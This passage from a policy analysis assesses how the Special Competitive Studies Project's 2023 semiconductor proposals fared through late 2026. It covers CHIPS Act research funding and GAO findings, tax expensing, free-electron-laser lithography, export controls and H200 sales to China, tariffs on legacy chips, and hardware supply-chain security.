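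An amendment to the call, NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), added the investment fund in the same month. The government can now invest in a company without paying for a specific project. Applicants cannot ask for an investment instead of a research award, because NIST decides which to consider. The table compares the fund with SCSP's design.

| Feature | SCSP's proposal, 2023 | The government's fund, 2026 |
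|---|---|---|
| Size | $500 million to start | No total announced; at least $10 million per application |
| Companies | Seed and early-stage start-ups | Domestic companies of any age or size |
| Profits | Reinvested in the fund or the Center | A return to the government; no promise to reinvest |
| Lifespan | 20 years | None stated; applications close in September 2029 |
| Managers | Private-sector professionals, possibly at an outside partner | The research office at NIST |
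| Private investors | Matching money and an advisory council | Optional |
| Incubator | Yes | None announced |

The $10 million minimum matters most, because many seed-stage companies need much less. A $500 million fund could make at most 50 investments of that size, but 250 if it put $2 million into each. NIST also weighs how likely each investment is to make money for the government. SCSP wanted profits too, but a fund can make money overall even if most of its companies fail. An official who has to defend each investment separately will tend to avoid risky ones. However, NIST can offer a company far more money than a seed fund could, which helps when the next step is an expensive prototype.

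GAO examined the new arrangements in August 2026 and found that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. By May, officials had not discussed the Center with the Pentagon, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, although the law gives all three a role. They had set up the fund without consulting the private sector, which was supposed to be a partner in it. GAO estimates that Commerce lost at least two years of planning and $64.1 million in unrecoverable bills because of the change of course.

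GAO recommended that Commerce write a plan and timetable for the Center, decide the future of its packaging programme, and restore the industry advisory committee that it let lapse in 2025. Commerce agreed to all three and has until August 2027. Natcast wrote a strategic plan for the Center in October 2024, almost three years before Commerce's deadline. In an analysis for the Harvard Kennedy School, Goetzel concludes that governments should start the research part of such programmes early and build something that private funders would support if public money stopped.

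### Research budgets

SCSP wanted more public research money to make up for companies' focus on short-term work. The CHIPS Act's $11 billion, spread over five years, comes to $2.2 billion a year, or about 4% of the roughly $50 billion the chip industry spends on research annually. SCSP cites an estimate that each extra federal dollar raises total research spending by $8. That seems high, since it means companies add $7 of their own, but the case for more public money holds with a much smaller figure.

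The CHIPS Act also authorised large increases for science agencies. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. SCSP asked it to appropriate the full amounts for chip and computing research, but Congress has not done so. The National Science Foundation, which funds research in most fields of science, had an authorised budget of about $15.6 billion for fiscal 2024 but received about $9.1 billion. For fiscal 2026 it received about $8.75 billion, roughly half the authorised $17.8 billion.

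Nobody knows exactly how much federal research funding goes to chips, because budgets group research by scientific field. SCSP asked Congress to commission an estimate. Helwig and Ebrahimi were still asking for regular figures in 2025.

SCSP also wanted assurance of lasting support for the CHIPS Act's research programmes after 2027. Some money will still be available then, but mainly because Commerce has been slow to spend the first appropriation of $11 billion. GAO found that the department had spent only $506.8 million, about 5% of the total. Its new awards, including preliminary ones, come to about $3.8 billion, which leaves more than $6 billion.

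NIST's own research on metrology, the science of measurement, has gone better than the other parts. SCSP had singled it out for continued funding. For example, chipmakers need to measure features buried inside stacked chips without cutting the chips open. NIST has spent about $347 million on 65 projects. One is complete, and Commerce plans to continue the other 64.

### Tax breaks for research and equipment

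SCSP made two tax proposals, and Congress adopted one of them in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, which permanently restored full expensing for equipment that companies acquire after 19 January 2025. The old allowance had fallen to 80% in 2023 and was due to disappear by 2027. A company paying the 21% corporate rate now saves $21 million in tax in the first year on a $100 million machine, compared with $4.2 million under the ordinary five-year schedule. Its total deductions are the same either way, but it gets the cash sooner, when it is still paying for the machine.

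Congress also extended full expensing to some new factory buildings, which SCSP had not asked for. It again let companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States, but they must still spread the cost of research abroad over 15 years. The change addresses one of SCSP's complaints about the tax code and gives companies a reason to do more of their research at home.

The other proposal was to double the Alternative Simplified Credit, a tax credit for research, from 14% to 28% in strategic industries. Congress left the rate at 14%, though it did pass the tax break that helps every industry with expensive machinery. The research credit applies only to spending above half of a company's average over the previous three years, so companies get back less than 14% of what they spend. A company that spends a steady $1 billion a year on qualifying research gets 14% of $500 million,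 or $70 million. SCSP's change would have made that $140 million.

### Printing chips with a particle accelerator

Among SCSP's proposals for new tools, the one for accelerator-based lithography has made unusual progress. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. They make it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Much of the light is lost on the way to the wafer, so a stronger source would let a machine print more wafers an hour.

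A particle accelerator can produce the same light in a device called a free-electron laser. The accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons wiggle from side to side and give off light with a wavelength of

λ = (λᵤ / 2γ²)(1 + K²/2)

Here λᵤ is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats, γ is the electrons' total energy divided by their energy at rest, and K depends on the strength and spacing of the magnets. If the pattern repeats every 2 centimetres and K is 1, electrons need about 540 million electronvolts of energy to produce light at 13.5 nanometres. Doubling their energy cuts the wavelength to a quarter, about 3.4 nanometres. In principle, the technique could therefore stay useful longer than today's machines, although shorter wavelengths would also need new mirrors and new light-sensitive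 coatings.

SCSP saw an American advantage in the accelerators at the Energy Department's laboratories, and noted that China had announced plans to build chip factories around accelerators. It wanted the Energy Department to hold an open competition and sign research agreements with companies, which would use the laboratories' technology to build prototypes. One large accelerator-based light source could supply several chip-printing machines, but a fault in the accelerator could stop them all at once.

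Commerce has since awarded $150 million to xLight, a start-up developing a free-electron laser for this purpose, and will receive equity in return. GAO reports that the money came through a request for applications to build and equip facilities that use accelerators as light sources. This is close to what SCSP described, but Commerce is paying instead of the Energy Department, and it has backed a single company. The award is about 0.5% of the cost of a $30 billion fab, which is enough to help develop the technology but far too little to equip a chip industry with it.

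### Packaging and immigration

Advanced packaging joins several small chips, or chiplets, so closely that they work almost as one, which can improve performance without smaller transistors. North America had only 3% of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2023. SCSP wanted the United States to lead in packaging innovation by 2030, with research on glass bases for chips and common standards that would let buyers combine chiplets from different companies. Commerce awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University in January 2025, but the programme has since stalled. Commerce terminated one award in April 2026. Another recipient stopped work in February, after Commerce had paid it $11.3 million but nothing for milestones it completed from May 2025 onwards. The third has received no money. In July Commerce was still deciding whether to keep the two remaining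 awards.

The immigration proposals have fared worse. About 40% of highly skilled chip workers in the United States were born abroad. SCSP asked Congress to exempt PhD holders in relevant fields from the H-1B visa cap, give green cards to science and engineering PhD graduates who join the chip industry, and create a visa for innovators in the field. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these. Universities and non-profit research institutes are already exempt from the cap, so the first proposal would mainly have helped companies. In September 2025, Trump instead imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. A large chipmaker can afford that for a few specialists, but for a start-up it could equal most of an engineer's annual salary.

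## Export controls, Chinese legacy chips and supply-chain security

The plan has one paragraph on export controls. SCSP expected China to gain ground in parts of the chip industry despite the controls, so it wanted them well funded to slow China down while the United States innovated faster. An endnote refers readers to SCSP's November 2022 report, *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage*, for specific proposals. By then the government's controls already went well beyond the Commission's recommendations.

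### From a two-generation lead to the largest possible one

The Commission wanted to restrict chipmaking machines and leave chips mostly unrestricted. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) warned that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips would seriously damage American chip companies. Machines were a better target because China depended on foreign ones. China accounted for 29% of world imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018, and none of the largest equipment manufacturers was Chinese.

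The most important lithography machines were extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML sells, and older argon fluoride immersion machines, which can still make chips of the 16-nanometre generation and below. The Commission asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for both, meaning that officials would refuse an export licence unless they saw a strong reason to grant it. The three countries had to act together because a Chinese chipmaker could otherwise buy from whichever one was still selling. They would also restrict parts such as mirrors and light sources, which would make it harder for Chinese fabs to repair their existing machines.

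AI chips would face lighter rules. American companies would certify that their most powerful chips were not for uses such as mass surveillance, and would report sales to China.

These measures served the Commission's goal of a two-generation lead over China. Each new generation of manufacturing technology traditionally took about two years, so the goal meant a lead of roughly four years. In 2023, SCSP estimated that China was two to three generations behind in leading-edge logic chips. By that estimate, the United States was meeting the goal when the plan came out.

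The White House had already dropped the goal of staying a couple of generations ahead. At an SCSP summit on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described that old approach as a "sliding scale". He said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" because so many other technologies depend on advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

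Under a sliding scale, American companies can sell China older products as their own technology advances, and the lead stays about the same. A government that wants the largest possible lead has to block those sales too, so its companies lose the revenue. Sullivan opened the speech by congratulating SCSP on a new report, but he then rejected a target that SCSP's predecessor had set. The choice of venue is therefore weak evidence that SCSP influenced the policy.

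### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Gregory Allen, an analyst SCSP cites, identified four aims: to stop China from getting the best AI chips, designing its own, manufacturing them, or building the equipment to do so.

Commerce also expanded its use of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC, for example, uses American machines and software in Taiwan, so it may need an American licence to make a chip for a Chinese customer. Commerce had used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2020, and in October 2022 it applied the rule to 28 more Chinese organisations.

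The first version of the controls had a large gap because it covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia kept the speed of its A100 chip, cut the data rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025), the Commerce Department concluded that such chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-rate test and extended the controls to many more chips and machines. It tightened them again in December 2024 and January 2025.

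Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licence requirements for advanced chipmaking machines in 2023. Neither country's rules name China, so they fall short of the joint presumption of denial that the Commission wanted, but they cover much of the same equipment.

### What SCSP wanted to add

SCSP published its proposals a month after the October 2022 rules, so the proposals could not have influenced those rules. SCSP wanted the government to go further, mainly by changing whom the controls apply to. Most American controls apply to particular buyers or to military uses. SCSP argued that this works badly in China, where the government deliberately combines civilian and military industry and a blacklisted company can buy through a subsidiary or a front. It proposed denying sensitive technology to all Chinese companies and to any company elsewhere whose ultimate owner is Chinese. One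 option was to presume that the Chinese armed forces would benefit from a sale unless the exporter showed otherwise.

SCSP also proposed replacing the presumption of denial with outright denial of export licences for sales to more than 600 blacklisted organisations. Suppliers to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had received licences worth billions of dollars despite the existing restrictions.

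SCSP proposed cooperating with allies through small groups of countries, each dealing with one field such as chips or quantum computing. The four existing international export-control groups generally need consensus, and Russia belongs to three of them. A group limited to the countries that produce a technology could act sooner. SCSP also asked for more money for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and for AI tools to help its small staff trace ownership and review licences.

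### Selling the H200 to China

Policy on AI chips has since moved away from both Sullivan's position and SCSP's. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running AI models. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications one by one. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, which described the sales as "in exchange for a cut of the revenue".

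Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records for AI chip exports to China on 19 November 2026. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), companies asked to export 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US approved 879,000, or about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military, so SCSP's proposal would have ruled them out.

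Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the United States approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. By late 2026, Beijing was apparently limiting H200 sales more than Washington was.

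American policy again amounts to a sliding scale. China may buy Nvidia's H200 but still not its Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer. This policy covers the chips China may buy, whereas the Commission's goal concerned those China could make itself.

Congress may soon write part of this into law. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. One is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other two appear to be the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act, which is meant to align allies' controls on chipmaking machines with American ones.

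Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach the measures to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the final text.

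### Whether the controls have worked

The best evidence for the controls is that Chinese companies still want American chips. Exporters sought licences for 3.4 million of them in six months, and AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies face growing demand for AI computing power. If Chinese suppliers could make enough good AI chips, far fewer companies would want an Nvidia model that is a generation old. The main obstacle therefore seems to be chip production, which the controls on chipmaking machines were meant to hold back. But Chinese chipmakers were already well behind in 2022, so the controls may explain only part of the shortage.

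Critics think the controls will backfire. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argues that they encourage China to develop its own machines and buy from suppliers in other countries, which would eventually weaken American leadership. American manufacturers fund research from sales, so losing a large market could slow them down.

China has domestic substitutes. According to SCSP, by 2023 the start-up Biren had released an AI chip roughly two to three years behind the industry leaders, and SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips in limited quantities. Chinese AI companies also use Huawei's Ascend chips in place of Nvidia's. Beijing limits H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power.

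It is harder to show that the controls caused this. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking equipment long before the United States widened its controls. Beijing also restricted H200 imports after Washington relaxed its export rules, which suggests that selling China more chips would not end its effort to replace them. The controls probably sped up a programme that China would have pursued anyway.

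SCSP expected China to become less dependent on American technology and concluded that the United States should use its advantage quickly. SCSP and Reinsch disagree largely about how much a delay is worth. Holding China back for a few years may justify some lost sales if those years matter a great deal for AI development, but keeping American companies' customers matters more if the competition lasts for decades. The case for restricting chipmaking machines is stronger than for restricting chips, because one advanced machine can produce chips for many years.

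### Legacy chips and pooled demand

The controls mainly covered advanced technology, so Chinese companies remained free to expand production of older chips. SCSP cites a 2023 forecast by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, for chips of 50 to 180 nanometres. It predicted that over the following three to five years, Chinese companies would add enough capacity to start production on another 900,000 wafers a month. The rest of the world would add capacity for 1.1 million, giving China 45% of the new capacity.

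Legacy chips are cheap, but they make up about 95% of the chips in cars. If subsidised Chinese factories sold them below cost, other manufacturers might close. Carmakers would then come to depend on China, which would be a danger even if nobody tampered with the chips.

SCSP proposed pooling demand among the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. The four would first study China's legacy-chip expansion together. They could then agree on common security rules and coordinate tariffs to give their manufacturers a protected market large enough to be profitable. If only the United States imposed tariffs, Chinese companies could sell the same chips in Europe and Japan, and many of those chips would still reach American buyers inside finished products, which a tariff on chips would not cover.

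The United States has mostly acted without its allies. In December 2024 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Chinese legacy chips under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. A year later it found that China's policies were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It imposed a new tariff of 0%, due to rise in June 2027 to a rate it would announce at least 30 days in advance. An earlier 50% tariff on Chinese chips had been in force since January 2025. The delayed increase gives buyers time to find other suppliers, but the new tariff does not cover chips inside imported products.

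### How likely are hidden flaws?

SCSP also feared sabotage. A manufacturer could add a hidden circuit, called a hardware trojan, that leaks data or shuts down a device on command. An operator can fix most software flaws with an update, but may have to replace a flawed chip. SCSP argued that if a Chinese company sold compromised chips to power or water utilities, an attacker could disrupt many utilities at once.

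There is good evidence that chips can be sabotaged, since researchers have built working chips with trojans in them, including one in a 2017 experiment that SCSP cites. But SCSP gives no example of a Chinese manufacturer selling sabotaged legacy chips. It cites a government warning about Chinese hackers who hid in router firmware, the built-in software that runs the devices. That threat is real, but hackers can change firmware after a device leaves the factory, whoever made its chips.

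The best-known public allegation of sabotaged hardware is also weak. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on circuit boards for Supermicro, an American server company. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story, and nobody has publicly confirmed it. The alleged spy chips were extra components on a board, which are easier to add than a hidden circuit inside a chip.

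Trojans are difficult to detect, so the lack of known cases does not prove that none exist. But a manufacturer of cheap chips often does not know which product each one will end up in, and a single discovery could ruin its exports. An attacker who wants to break into a utility can usually find an ordinary software flaw to use instead. The risk justifies special care with military systems and the most important parts of the power grid, but it is a weak reason to treat every Chinese chip as a threat.

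SCSP wanted allied governments to jointly fund research on safer hardware. One of its examples is the physically unclonable function, which uses tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint. A buyer can use it to check that a chip is the one the manufacturer shipped, but not whether the manufacturer was honest.

### The federal ban on certain Chinese chips

Congress had already passed one restriction on chip purchases before SCSP published the plan. Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 applies to all executive agencies and names three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. The Defense and Commerce Secretaries can add other companies with ties to hostile governments. SCSP gets both the buyers and the suppliers wrong when it describes the section as a limit on the Defense Department's purchases of chips from "countries of concern". It may have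 confused the section with a different law, mentioned in its 2022 report, that stops the Defense Department from buying Chinese printed circuit boards from January 2027.

SCSP was right that the ban does not cover private operators of critical infrastructure and does not start until December 2027. It was also right that the ban has loopholes, such as letting agencies keep equipment they already have and letting contractors rely on their suppliers' word about where chips come from. In May 2024, the council that writes federal purchasing rules published a notice asking for comments, its first formal step towards a rule implementing the ban.

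### Component lists, risk ratings and device standards

About half the companies the Commerce Department surveyed about legacy chips in 2024 could not say whether their products contained Chinese ones. SCSP proposed requiring companies that sell to the government or to operators of critical infrastructure to provide a hardware bill of materials, which lists a product's components and where each comes from. If someone then found a flaw in a particular chip, a utility could quickly check which of its machines contained it.

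Such a list is reliable only if suppliers fill it in accurately, and a chip's origin can be ambiguous. An American company may design a chip, have it made in China and send it to Malaysia for packaging. The list would be useful only if it named the company responsible for each step.

The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a voluntary format for these component lists in September 2023, but no general federal requirement appears to have followed. The Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to submit such lists under its connected-car rule, but dropped the requirement from the final version, issued in January 2025. The rule, which bans certain Chinese and Russian communications hardware, is based on a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains that SCSP had suggested using against high-risk suppliers.

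SCSP also wanted the Commerce Department to rate chips for critical infrastructure as high, medium or low risk, but did not say how the department should choose the rating. A rating based on the country of origin would add little to a component list, while one based on testing would require a reliable way to find trojans. The department does not appear to have set up a rating system of this kind.

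SCSP's last proposal in this area was to extend security standards for connected devices, such as sensors and cameras, to critical infrastructure. It called for full implementation of the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020. But that law covers devices that federal agencies own or control, so binding rules for private utilities would probably need a different legal basis. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission created the Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for connected devices, but it is voluntary and meant for consumer products.
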